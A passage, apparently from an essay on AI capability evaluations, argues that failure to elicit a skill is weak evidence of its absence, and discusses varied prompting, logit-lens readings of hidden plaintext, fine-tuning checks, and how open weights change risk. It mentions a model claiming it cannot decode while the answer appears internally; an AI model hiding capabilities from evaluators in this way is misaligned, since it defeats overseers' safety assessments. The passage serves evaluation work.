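which is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. An evaluator can report this figure together with the prompts, the number of attempts and any tools the model could use. "The model lacks the skill" is a much stronger claim, and no current predictor can justify it.

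Failure to find a skill is stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the evaluator has tried varied prompts rather than repeating the same one. In *Latent Introspection*, accuracy differed by 34 percentage points between prompts, and a sensible evaluator might never have tried the best one. Internal readings, such as those from the logit lens, can suggest where to look further. If a model responds that it can't decode a message but the plaintext appears in its middle layers, that is a good reason to keep trying prompts. Not finding the plaintext is less informative, because the logit lens misses a lot.

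A serious attempt at further training provides stronger evidence. If a model still can't do a task after training on many good examples, it probably didn't have a nearly complete routine that the right prompt could have activated. But the training could have gone wrong, so the evaluator should check that the same procedure works for a comparable skill.

How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on who will have access to the model. People who can only type prompts can't apply a steering vector, so they can't use a skill in the fourth state until someone finds a prompt for it. If the weights are public, anyone with enough expertise and computing power can steer or train the model. The data, time and money needed to get the model to perform the skill then matter more than whether the skill was hidden or absent.
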